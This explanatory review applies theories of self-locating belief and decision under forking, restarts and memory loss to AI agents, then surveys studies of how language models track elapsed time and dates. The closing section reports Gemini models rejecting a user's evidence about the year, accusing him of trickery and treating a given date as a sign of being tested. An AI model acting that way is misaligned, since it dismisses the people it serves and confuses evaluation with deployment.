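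Weatherson raises a further difficulty about cases with no limit on the number of copies. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases him, creates two duplicates and rolls again. If this roll is a 6, he tortures both duplicates. If not, he creates two duplicates of each, and so on until he rolls a 6. Each Odysseus has a 1 in 6 chance of torture when Dr. Evil rolls for him. But if there are three in total, Dr. Evil tortures two of them, and if there are seven, he tortures four. Under indifference, the probability of torture is above 1/2 whatever the total.

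An operator's servers can hold only finitely many copies, and this limit removes the conflict. If Dr. Evil had to stop after twenty rounds, then in one possible history he would never roll a 6 and would torture none of a very large number of copies. The probability would then no longer exceed 1/2 for every possible total.

Weatherson's objection that indistinguishability isn't transitive also doesn't apply to software. A thousand duplicates could be in cells whose colors change so gradually that no one could tell neighboring cells apart, although the first is green and the five-hundredth is red. If each duplicate had to give equal credence to being in any two neighboring cells, she would have to give equal credence to all thousand, even if she could see that her walls were green. Two program states are either identical or not, so a series of small differences can't lead to this result.

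Elga admits that one consequence of indifference makes him uncomfortable. Dr. Evil could protect himself by making hundreds of duplicates of his own, and his enemies could respond by making thousands. Anyone able to copy an agent could influence its beliefs about which copy it is. This is a practical concern for AI agents. *The Artificial Self* argues that because people can copy, edit and simulate AI systems without the systems' knowledge, these systems face different strategic considerations from humans with the same goals.

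### From one agent to several successors

Indifference concerns a single moment and does not determine how the copies should update the credences the agent had before the fork. In *Belief update across fission*, Schwarz (2015) treats this as a design question, asking which update method one should build into intelligent amoebae that regularly divide. The designer can answer it without settling whether an amoeba survives the division.

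In Schwarz's main example, a machine scans and destroys a sleeping man named Fred. If a fair coin lands heads, the machine rebuilds him on one moon. If it lands tails, it rebuilds him on that moon and on a second one. The shifting rule moves the credence in each possibility to its successor, but the tails possibility has two successors. If each inherited the full 1/2, the credences would add up to 3/2. Schwarz therefore divides the inheritance:

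Cr⁺(w) = Σᵥ Cr(v) · τᵥ(w)

Here τᵥ(w) is the share of the credence in possibility v that passes to its successor w. With equal shares, Fred's successors assign 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails positions. In the travel example, equal shares give 1/2 to running alone and 1/20 to each of the ten positions after a fork, as self-sampling does. Schwarz allows unequal shares, such as when one successor is in a deceptive environment. Dr. Evil could then remain more than 50% confident that he is not Dup.

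Schwarz's rule has the same odd consequence as Lewis's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. A travel agent that learned it was the original would be 91% confident that there were no forks, even if the operator had not yet tossed the coin that would decide whether to start them.

To argue for dividing credence among the copies, Schwarz considers what they learn next. Suppose the operator forks the agent with probability 1/2 and shows one copy a red notice and the other a blue one. Otherwise the operator resumes only one copy and shows it a red or blue notice at random. As with the red and blue papers that Beauty's friend showed her, an agent that sees red and conditions only on some copy seeing red becomes 2/3 confident in the fork, and the same holds for blue. Under Schwarz's rule, an agent that sees red also rules out being the forked copy that sees blue, so its credence in the fork stays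 at 1/2.

Schwarz's own version involves the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a measurement splits the observer into successors who see different results. Someone who conditioned only on somebody having seen a given result would become more confident in this interpretation with every measurement, whatever the result. That is a good reason to reject the method for measurements, and the case of the red and blue notices has the same structure.

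Such an agent can also accept two bets that together lose money whether or not there is a fork, if only one copy's results are counted. Before any fork, it would consider a bet fair if it won $3 without a fork and lost $3 with one. After seeing either color, it would consider a bet fair if it won $2 with a fork and lost $4 without one. Together, these bets lose $1 in either case. But if there is a fork, both copies make the second bet, and the combined result is a gain of $1.

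Schwarz acknowledges that adding up all the copies' bets reverses the argument. An agent that divides its credence would accept a bet that wins $10 with a fork and loses $9 without one. Each copy would later accept a bet that wins $8 without a fork and loses $7 with one. Together the bets lose $4 if there is a fork and $1 if there isn't. Schwarz replies that several people can each bet sensibly for themselves and still lose money as a group. This reply is convincing for Fred's successors if each cares only about his own money, but less so for copies of the travel agent that spend from one customer's account.

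Dividing credence can also conflict with Elga's principle. In a variant of Schwarz's twin-planets example, identical copies of an agent run on servers A and B, and each has credence 1/2 that it is on A. Both know that the operator is about to fork the copy on A into two. After the fork, Schwarz's rule gives credence 1/2 to being the copy on B and 1/4 to being each of the copies from A. Elga's principle gives 1/3 to each, because all three are in the same state in the same world. An agent that works out its credences afresh from its text, as a language model does, has no earlier credence to divide, so it would more naturally arrive at 1/3 unless its notes led it to a different answer.

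Schwarz thinks that before a fork, an agent that knows the plan has nothing to be uncertain about, including which copy it will become. In his view, it knows that one successor will see red and another blue, and there is no further fact about which one it will be. On David Lewis's view of personal identity, two people share one body until the split, so each could wonder which of them he is. Schwarz shows that this disagreement doesn't affect the copies' later credences, because dividing the credence before the fork gives the same result as dividing it afterwards, provided the shares are the same. For planning, the agent should assume that every copy will exist and write notes that all of them can use.

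An operator may later merge the copies. Schwarz sets this case aside, but mentions Meacham's suggestion of mixing the copies' credences and explains what mixing could miss. Suppose one copy has learned that the payment either failed or is still pending, and another has learned that it did not fail. The merged agent should conclude that the payment is pending, which neither copy knew, so it needs the copies' evidence as well as their credences.

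Schwarz's halfer answer for Fred does not automatically carry over to Sleeping Beauty, because Beauty must lose what she learned on Monday, while Fred's successors can keep everything he knew. Applied literally, the shifting rule would make Beauty certain of the day on each awakening, which the drug prevents. Schwarz also considers a version of the rule that relates Beauty's present credences to her present beliefs about her earlier credences, which gives 1/3 for Beauty and still gives 1/2 for Fred. An agent could therefore consistently reason like a halfer after a fork and like a thirder after a rollback. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) examines how Beauty should update when she cannot avoid losing information.

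### Copies in the theory of ideal agents

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known model of an ideal agent. It considers every environment that a program could compute, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists some of its unrealistic assumptions, including perfect memory, vast computing resources and an inability to modify itself. The standard model also includes only one agent.

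Laurent Orseau added copying in *The Multi-slot Framework*, a paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). Agents occupy numbered slots, which resemble computers. At each step, every agent produces an action and the new contents of its memory. The environment then determines which slots are copied to which, makes all the copies at once, and sends an observation to each occupied slot. An agent cannot see its slot number, which copies were made, or the other agents' actions.

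An agent stays in its slot only if the environment copies the slot onto itself. If the environment copies it only to a different slot, the agent has been teleported, and if to several slots, it has been forked. If the environment makes no copy, the agent is deleted. All four outcomes result from the same copying operation, and an agent's memory need not show which of them has just occurred.

Copying also makes it unclear which future rewards an agent should try to maximize. A single agent can add up the rewards it expects to observe, but an agent that the environment may copy has several possible streams of observations. Orseau found no single obvious definition of the rewards such an agent should count and proposed several, some based on the agent's location and others on the set of its copies. An agent has reason to care what happens to a copy elsewhere if it counts all its copies' rewards,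 but not if it counts only the rewards in its present slot. Orseau's companion paper uses the framework to study thought experiments about identity, such as teleportation.

Orseau's formal results exclude interaction between agents, but copies of the travel agent interact as soon as two of them use the same bank account. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why AIXI cannot handle such cases. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, and AIXI itself does not meet this condition. An environment that contains a second AIXI may not meet it either. If it doesn't, AIXI never considers the true environment, so no amount of evidence that a copy of itself is at work can make it confident of the truth.

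## How should these probabilities guide what it does?

When the travel agent resumes in what may be a crash loop, a halfer's credence in the fault is 0.01 and a thirder's is 0.99. Both could still handle the unanswered payment the same way, because what an agent should do depends on how many times its choice takes effect as well as on its credences. If the software restarts the agent 9,900 times from one checkpoint, the agent faces the same choice 9,900 times.

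Halpern uses a guessing game to separate credence from action. Each time Beauty wakes, she says "heads" or "tails" and wins $1 if she is right. Always saying "tails" wins her $2 when the coin lands tails and nothing when it lands heads, an average of $1, while always saying "heads" averages 50 cents. So even a halfer should say "tails". But if the researchers pay her only once per experiment, both answers earn 50 cents on average, and even a thirder has no reason to prefer "tails".

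### Two sets of losing bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, like the one in Hedden's example. Christopher Hitchcock designed one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a $15 bet that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. At each awakening, the bookmaker sells her a $10 bet that pays $20 if it landed heads. A halfer considers both prices fair, so a tiny bonus is enough to make her accept. The bookmaker doesn't need to know more than she does, and can even sleep and wake on her schedule, with the same memory loss.

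| Hitchcock's bets | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's bet on heads | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet on heads | No bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

In Halpern's mirror-image reply, Beauty pays $15 on Sunday for a bet that pays $30 if the coin lands heads. At each awakening, the bookmaker offers her a $20 bet that pays $30 on tails, but settles it only once per experiment. If the coin lands tails and she accepts on both days, she pays one $20 stake and collects one $30 prize. With a credence of 2/3 in tails, she expects to gain 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = 0, so the bet seems fair.

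| Halpern's bets | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet on heads | +$15 | −$15 |
| Bet on tails, settled once | −$20 | +$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Hitchcock's bookmaker settles the later bet at every awakening, while Halpern's settles it once per experiment. Halpern concludes that it is unclear which betting game we should use to measure the credence of someone who doesn't know the time.

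### Counting one choice or all of them

Whether Beauty accepts these bets also depends on her decision theory. An agent following causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause, while one following evidential decision theory judges it by what would probably be true if the agent took it. Accepting a bet on Monday does not cause Beauty to accept one on Tuesday, but it is strong evidence that she will, because she will be in the same state on both days.

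A causal halfer values Hitchcock's later bet at 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $10 = $0, so she accepts it when the bonus is added. An evidential halfer expects to lose the bet twice if the coin landed tails. She values it at 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5 and refuses it, so Hitchcock's Dutch book does not work against her.

Halpern's Dutch book works against an evidential thirder, who expects to accept at both awakenings and collect once. A causal thirder who understands the terms has no reason to accept every time. If she expects to accept on the other day, accepting now gains her nothing after tails and loses her $20 after heads. Briggs gives a cleaner Dutch book against the evidential thirder. Its later bet loses $20 after heads and wins $5 at each awakening after tails. The totals are the same as in Halpern's, and a causal thirder refuses the later bet.

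Briggs also proved a general result about such bets. With Pr(r) for the probability of a history and n(r) for its number of awakenings, as before, let x(r) be what the bet pays at each awakening. Leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the sign, the two kinds of agent accept when

causal thirder: Σ [n(r) Pr(r)] × x(r) > 0

evidential halfer: Σ Pr(r) × [n(r) x(r)] > 0

The sums are equal because the thirder includes the number of awakenings in her credence, while the halfer includes it in the stakes. Briggs showed that an agent who bets in this way is immune to Dutch books, assuming that she bets the same way whenever she is in the same state, and that accepting a bet is not evidence about the coin and has no effects beyond the stated payoff. A causal halfer never counts the extra awakenings and an evidential thirder counts them twice, so both are vulnerable to Dutch books.

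Evidential decision theory does not protect Lewis's kind of halfer from a sure loss. Her credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust proposed offering her a bet at that moment. Suppose she has bought Hitchcock's Sunday bet on tails and now pays $20 for a bet that returns $30 on heads. She loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. Each history has only one Monday, so she has no second choice to take into account. A double halfer refuses the Monday bet because her credence in heads is still 1/2.

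*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that being open to a Dutch book does not show that a halfer is irrational. Even if that is right, a customer whose agent takes the bets with her money still loses money.

### The absent-minded driver

In the betting cases, Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes. Piccione and Rubinstein devised a problem in which the agent's choices affect where it is likely to be. A driver is on a highway with two exits that look the same to him, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1.

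Before leaving, he plans to continue with probability p at any exit he reaches. His expected payoff is

V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing would give him 1, and always exiting would give him 0.

The trouble starts when he reaches an exit. Under this plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so if he reasons like a thirder, his credence that he is at the first is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders p for this exit and any later one. Keeping that credence fixed, he expects

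3/5 × [p² + 4p(1 − p)] + 2/5 × [p + 4(1 − p)]

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to p = 2/3. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. The one plan he would not want to revise in this way is p = 4/9, which was worth only about 1.19 when he set out.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that the driver controls only what he does at the exit where he is now. He also knows that the same reasoning applies at the other exit. If he takes it as given that he continues there with probability 2/3, his options are worth

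exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

continue now: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Neither option is better, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this is only one reasonable way to understand the problem. They ask why the driver should assume that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. Both sides have a point when the driver is an AI agent whose operator may roll it back. The agent cannot bind its later self with a resolution, because the rollback erases it. But a program in the same state is likely to reach the same resolution again.

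A driver who reasons like a halfer can use that evidence and still follow the best plan. The table shows the probability of continuing that each kind of driver would settle on, with the expected payoff, as calculated before the trip, in parentheses.

| | Counts only the present choice | Treats both choices as one |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 2/3 (1.333) | 0.53 (1.275) |
| Halfer | 0.74 (1.316) | 2/3 (1.333) |

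As with the bets, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer do best. The evidential thirder mistakenly maximizes (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p). A reader's comment on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* explains that this quantity counts twice every trip that reaches both exits, although each trip pays off only once.

Even a driver who follows the best plan expects a payoff of 4/3 when he sets out but 8/5 at an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) explains how both values can be right, using a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. If the driver continues with probability 1/2 at each exit, a ticket bought before the trip is worth only $25, because the car passes both exits a quarter of the time. But a passenger who buys a ticket at every exit he reaches makes an average profit of $5 per trip. He buys two tickets on every winning trip and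 only one on half of all trips, so more than a quarter of his tickets win.

### Paying again in a crash loop

The travel agent has a similar choice about the unanswered payment. Suppose that in the faulty history the payment went through before the first crash, and in the healthy history it failed. The fault crashes the agent soon after each restart, whatever the agent does. If the agent pays without checking, it loses D at every restart in the faulty history and nothing in the healthy one. Checking with the bank costs c each time and always prevents a duplicate payment.

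A thirder who counts one choice expects to lose 0.99D by paying, so it checks if c is less than about 0.99D. A halfer who counts every linked choice compares

pay: 0.01 × 9,900 × D = 99D

check: (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,900) × c = 99.99c

It checks if c is less than 99D/99.99, which is also about 0.99D. These totals are the two policies' average losses per task, so both agents follow the best policy.

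| How the agent reasons | Its credence in the fault | It checks if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder, counting one choice | 0.99 | 0.99D |
| Halfer, counting all linked choices | 0.01 | 0.99D |
| Halfer, counting one choice | 0.01 | 0.01D |
| Thirder, counting all linked choices | 0.99 | 0.999999D |

If D is $200 and c is $5, a halfer who counts one choice expects to lose only $2 by paying without checking, so it doesn't check. This policy costs an average of $19,800 per task, while checking every time costs about $500. A thirder who counts all the linked choices makes the much smaller mistake of checking too often, and only when a check costs almost as much as a duplicate payment.

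The halfer who counts one choice minimizes the average cost per restart, because averaged over the restarts within each history, paying costs 0.01D and checking costs c. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the operator wants to minimize. In Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, an agent uses the probabilities of whole histories and acts as if it controlled all the decisions linked to its own. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, such an agent bets like a thirder if it cares about the total payoff and like a halfer if it cares about the average. The travel agent should care about the total, because every duplicate payment comes out of the customer's account. So should ten forked copies that share her account.

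### Where the agreement fails

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended these pairings from bets to decisions like the driver's. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) draws on their work to compare the two theories of belief. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer will always find the best advance policy acceptable, but they may also accept worse ones.

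For the thirder, consider a small change of policy in one information set, which shifts a probability ε from one action to another. To a first approximation, the expected payoff before the task begins changes by

ε × Σₕ P(reaching h) × (gain from switching at h alone)

where h ranges over the points in the information set. A thirder's credence in being at each point is proportional to the probability of reaching it, so the sum has the same sign as the gain she expects from switching now. If the policy is the best one, no small change can improve it, and she has no reason to switch. But a policy that no small change can improve may still be much worse than a very different policy.

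*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls a policy ratifiable if it is causally optimal assuming the agent follows it. In the driver's problem, p = 2/3 is the only ratifiable policy for a thirder. A small change to the crash loop produces two ratifiable policies.

Suppose the bank lets one duplicate payment through and blocks any others, so the most the customer can lose is $200. If the agent expects to check at all its other restarts, paying now has an expected cost of about $198, so it should spend $5 on checking. If it expects to pay at all its other restarts, a duplicate will get through in the faulty history whatever it does now, so checking would waste $5. Always checking and always paying are both ratifiable, but checking costs about $500 per task on average and paying costs $2. A causal thirder could settle on either policy, while an evidential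 halfer compares the totals and pays.

In the original loop, the agent could add up the costs of its separate choices, but here the effect of one payment depends on the others. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that when payoffs are additive, a causal thirder always maximizes her total expected payoff, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. When payoffs aren't additive, a bad result may come from failing to coordinate with past and future selves, so it doesn't necessarily mean the agent's credences are wrong.

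An evidential halfer can also fail to coordinate if the choices occur in different information sets. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a decision-maker forgets his first move before making his second. The travel agent would be in the same position if it booked a room at one of two hotels and then, after compaction removed that choice from its notes, booked a taxi to one of them. Suppose the customer gets 3 if both bookings are for the better hotel, 1 if both are for the worse one, and 0 if they don't match. If the agent expects to send the taxi to the worse hotel, it should book a room there, and if it expects to have booked that room, it should send the taxi there. It can therefore get stuck on the worse hotel, because changing only one of the bookings would lower the payoff from 1 to 0.

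Evidential reasoning can also lead an agent to treat its choice as evidence about too many of its other choices. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) presents a set of bets that guarantees a loss for halfers and thirders alike, provided Beauty treats her choice as evidence about what she would do with different but symmetric information.

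The red and blue papers from the earlier version of the Sleeping Beauty problem show how this can happen. After tails, Beauty sees both colors, and the halfer rule puts her credence in heads at 1/3 whichever she sees. Suppose she sees red and assumes that she would make the same choice on seeing blue. Briggs's bet, which loses $20 after heads and wins $5 at each awakening after tails, then seems fair to her:

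1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × (2 × $5) = 0

If she has also bought Halpern's Sunday bet on heads, she loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. She counts the second awakening twice, first when the colors make her more confident of tails and again when she links the two choices. A travel agent that sees a random code in each resumption notice could make the same mistake.

Some problems have no ratifiable policy if the agent cannot randomize. If the driver must always continue or always exit, his best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. But if he expects to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting now is worth 2. If he expects always to exit, he must be at the first exit, where continuing is better. A language model that always gives the same output for the same text has the same limitation as this driver, unlike one that chooses its words partly at random.

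### Choosing the policy in advance

The driver can avoid all this by working out the best plan before he leaves and following it at every exit. Dai defends this solution, which is essentially updateless decision theory, where an agent acts on the policy that would have been best in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein remain undecided about the paradox, but they agree that the driver should commit to the best plan if he can.

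A policy assigns an action to each information set, so the agent can still respond to what it reads. To choose a policy, the agent needs the probabilities of the possible histories and the loss from each policy in each history. It does not need a credence about which restart it is in. In the crash loop, it only needs to compare 99D with 99.99c, and a halfer and a thirder can agree on that comparison.

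Dai is not fully satisfied with this solution, because it gives the right decisions without using the driver's probability of being at a particular exit. That probability still matters if someone asks the driver where he thinks he is, but leaving it out seems a minor drawback for an agent that has to act.

An agent that works out its policy only after resuming should start from the fault probability of 0.01 in its notes, then add up the losses from all 9,900 linked choices. If it first applied the thirder rule, which raises its credence in the fault to 0.99, it would count the restarts twice, like the thirder in the last row of the table.

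The best policy also depends on what the agent will be able to read. If the travel agent in the original loop can't tell how often it has restarted, its best policy is to check every time, at about $500 per task. With the restart counter described earlier, it can pay without checking when the counter shows 1, and neither pay nor check when it shows 2 or more. This reduces the average cost per task to $2.

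## How well do current AI systems handle gaps in time?

A restart counter or a clock reading helps only if the model acts on it. Researchers have tested language models on gaps of a few seconds to several months. Most recent models can read a clock and compare two dates, but many still give advice that makes sense only if no time has passed.

### What a model can sense

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai et al., 2025) points out that the number of tokens a model has written is a rough guide to how long it has been writing, because it writes at a fairly steady speed. The wait between messages produces no tokens, so the model can't estimate its length this way. The length of the next message doesn't help either, since a user can spend an hour writing one line or paste in ten pages at once.

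Models treat the length of a text as a sign of how long it took to generate. Wang and colleagues gave six models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. With no other cue, the models correctly chose the longer text in 67% to 92% of cases. They then added timestamps showing that the longer text had taken less time. The two smallest models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, were right in only 48% and 27% of these cases, while the two models trained to reason at length were right in at least 98%.

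A model can't measure its own speed, even while it is writing. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that 200 tokens of code can take 4 seconds on one computer and 20 on another. Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how long they would need for each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times, as if they were estimating for a person. The estimates of two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, had no significant correlation with the actual durations.

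A pause adds no tokens to the context, so the harness has to supply the time. It usually does so in the text, but *ChronoState* (2026) gives the model the elapsed time through a hidden channel separate from the prompt.

### Estimating how long a task took

Agents do much better when their transcripts contain traces of time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness. Their full set has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. For 23 of these, they let the agent finish, forked the session, and asked the copy how long the task had taken.

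With a tool that reported elapsed time, the agents' answers were almost exact. Without it, they still did well, and Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. The transcripts contained file dates, log entries and the running times of tests, and many agents searched them for clock readings. When the researchers removed these cues, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. On the other tasks, the typical error was a factor of between 1.4 and 2.0. The researchers removed the models' hidden reasoning along with the cues, so the missing cues may not explain the whole increase.

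These results concern time spent working, which leaves more evidence than time spent paused. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the correlation between the number of events in a transcript and the running time was 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. An agent could therefore estimate its working time fairly well by counting events, but a month-long pause adds no events to the transcript.

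In AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies work together, the agents judged durations accurately when they could see timestamps. But their typical error was more than twice as large across 6,070 logged periods in which they chose to wait.

An agent with a clock can still start counting from the wrong moment. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1, running in Codex, to work on a chemistry question for 75 seconds. It first checked the clock after ten minutes of thinking, started counting from that reading, and answered after 15 minutes. A resumed agent could overlook its whole pause in the same way if its notes didn't record when it had stopped.

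### Deciding whether to check again

In ordinary work, an agent has to recognize when elapsed time matters without being asked how much has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset to test this, TicToc, which contains 1,864 dialogues in 76 scenarios ranging from facts about planets to stock prices. In each dialogue, the agent has already used a tool, such as one for looking something up or making a booking, and the user then asks a question that depends on the result. The agent can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again.

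Each dialogue has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. In fast-changing scenarios the gaps average 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours, and in slow-changing ones 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should check again. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the judges had a clear preference.

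The researchers scored each model by averaging two rates: how often it checked when people wanted a check, and how often it answered directly when they didn't. A model that always checks scores 50%, as does one that never checks or guesses at random. They tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the three versions of a dialogue are identical, so it is unsurprising that the best score was just above 55%.

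With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. A model would score 65% if, for example, it checked in 80% of the cases where people wanted a check and in 50% of those where they didn't. Timestamps made most models check more often in both kinds of case, so the models seem to have treated them as a general cue to check. Models also checked more often in longer conversations, even when the gaps were of similar length. Stating the gap outright, as in "2 minutes passed", made no difference for most models and raised the others' scores by at most 4 points.

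The reasoning traces of six Qwen3 models help explain this. Fewer than 4% contained a timestamp, and fewer than 16% contained even a general word about time, such as "hour" or "date". Small models also sometimes acted against the conclusions in their reasoning. In a quarter of all cases, Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning concluded with a decision to answer directly, but the model then called the tool.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably, but not most other models. Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from 50 of the scenarios. All five then scored far higher on the other 26 scenarios, so they had learned more than the answers to the training scenarios.

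TicToc measures agreement with people's intuitions, which may differ from the best policy. The earlier travel agent calculations showed that whether to check also depends on how much checking costs and how much could be lost, and the judges did not have to put a monetary value on either.

### Knowing the date and ignoring it

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested newer models in a situation very close to pause and resumption. In one case, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant notes that she should fast and rest beforehand. On 5 June she returns to the same conversation and asks what she should do that evening. The notes don't show whether she attended. A good answer would suggest something suitable for the evening without telling her to prepare for the check-up.

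The researchers kept the conversation the same and changed only the clock, setting it to 1 day before the event or to 30 or 120 days after it. The agent could check the time by calling a clock tool. The four models, out of five, that showed their reasoning called the tool in 93.5% of cases when the user's message gave no date. But in 42 of all 92 responses where a model had checked the clock and seen a date after the event, the model still treated the event as upcoming.

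The models had noticed the date. The next table shows results for the four models that showed their reasoning. The first two columns include cases where the researchers supplied the date or a clock reading, while the last column covers only cases where the model called the clock itself.

| Model | Reasoning notes that the date has passed | Notes this, but still treats the event as upcoming | Advice acceptable |
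|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| hy3 | 97% | 6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 67% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 60% | 13% |

The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never called the clock after the event date and treated the event as upcoming in 25 of 26 cases.

The models made this mistake more often after a longer gap, even though a longer gap should make it easier to avoid. When given a clock reading, they treated the event as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suggest that words such as "tonight" and "tomorrow" are part of the cause. The old notes included a plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow, and a model reading them in June can apply those words to the present evening. Titelbaum's method of replacing tensed sentences with eternal ones is meant to prevent this kind of error. If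 the notes said "rest on the evening of 5 May", the model could not as easily copy them into its advice for June.

The harness can also do part of the reasoning for the model. Putting the current date in the user's message reduced the error from 71 of 118 matched cases to 28. Adding a note that the event date had passed reduced it from 73 of 123 cases to none. But with that note, some models seem to have assumed that the user had attended the event. A simple word search found words associated with completion in 54% of these responses, but it also counted cautious phrases, so this figure probably overstates the problem.

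The study used invented conversations in Chinese and mostly automated scoring, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The difference between the two DeepSeek versions is more informative. Both detected that the date had passed, but only the newer one consistently changed its advice, so the failure isn't inherent to language models.

### Working to a deadline

Time also matters within a conversation. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer. Each message used up time at 150 words a minute, to imitate speech, and the agents knew this. Both agents ran on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time. They reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message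 also gave the time remaining.

The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the agents accepted them more often when they could see the time running out. The same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of messages, so poor negotiating skill doesn't explain the failures. The negotiations averaged about 630 words, or about 250 seconds of simulated speech, so the agents could have estimated most of the elapsed time by counting words.

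A repeated warning that the deadline was approaching, with no number in it, led to more deals than the countdown did, so not knowing how many seconds were left was only part of the problem. In May 2026, the researchers also tried telling agents to keep track of the time themselves. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Limit given once | Told to track the time | Time remaining in every message |
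|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 56 | 70 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2 | 36 | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16 | 14 | 35 |

An instruction that helps one model may not help another. In the main experiment, time updates produced a statistically significant improvement in five of the ten model configurations tested. Qwen3-8B without reasoning reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations with or without the updates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal under any condition, so its results are weak evidence of how well it handles time.

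Newer agents with clocks can keep to a schedule much more closely, but this too depends on the model. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Fable 5.1 in only 4%. Swapping the harnesses of Astra and Fable changed the results far less than changing the model did. Astra didn't always work for the whole period, though. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to wait.

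### Refusing to believe the date

Some models refuse to accept the current date. The day before Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection, and it accused him of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it kept dismissing his evidence. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologized.

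Web access did not always end a model's confusion about the date. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but in its reasoning it treated news reports from 2026 as possible satire or signs of an alternate reality. On another question, it took the date given in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that someone was testing it.

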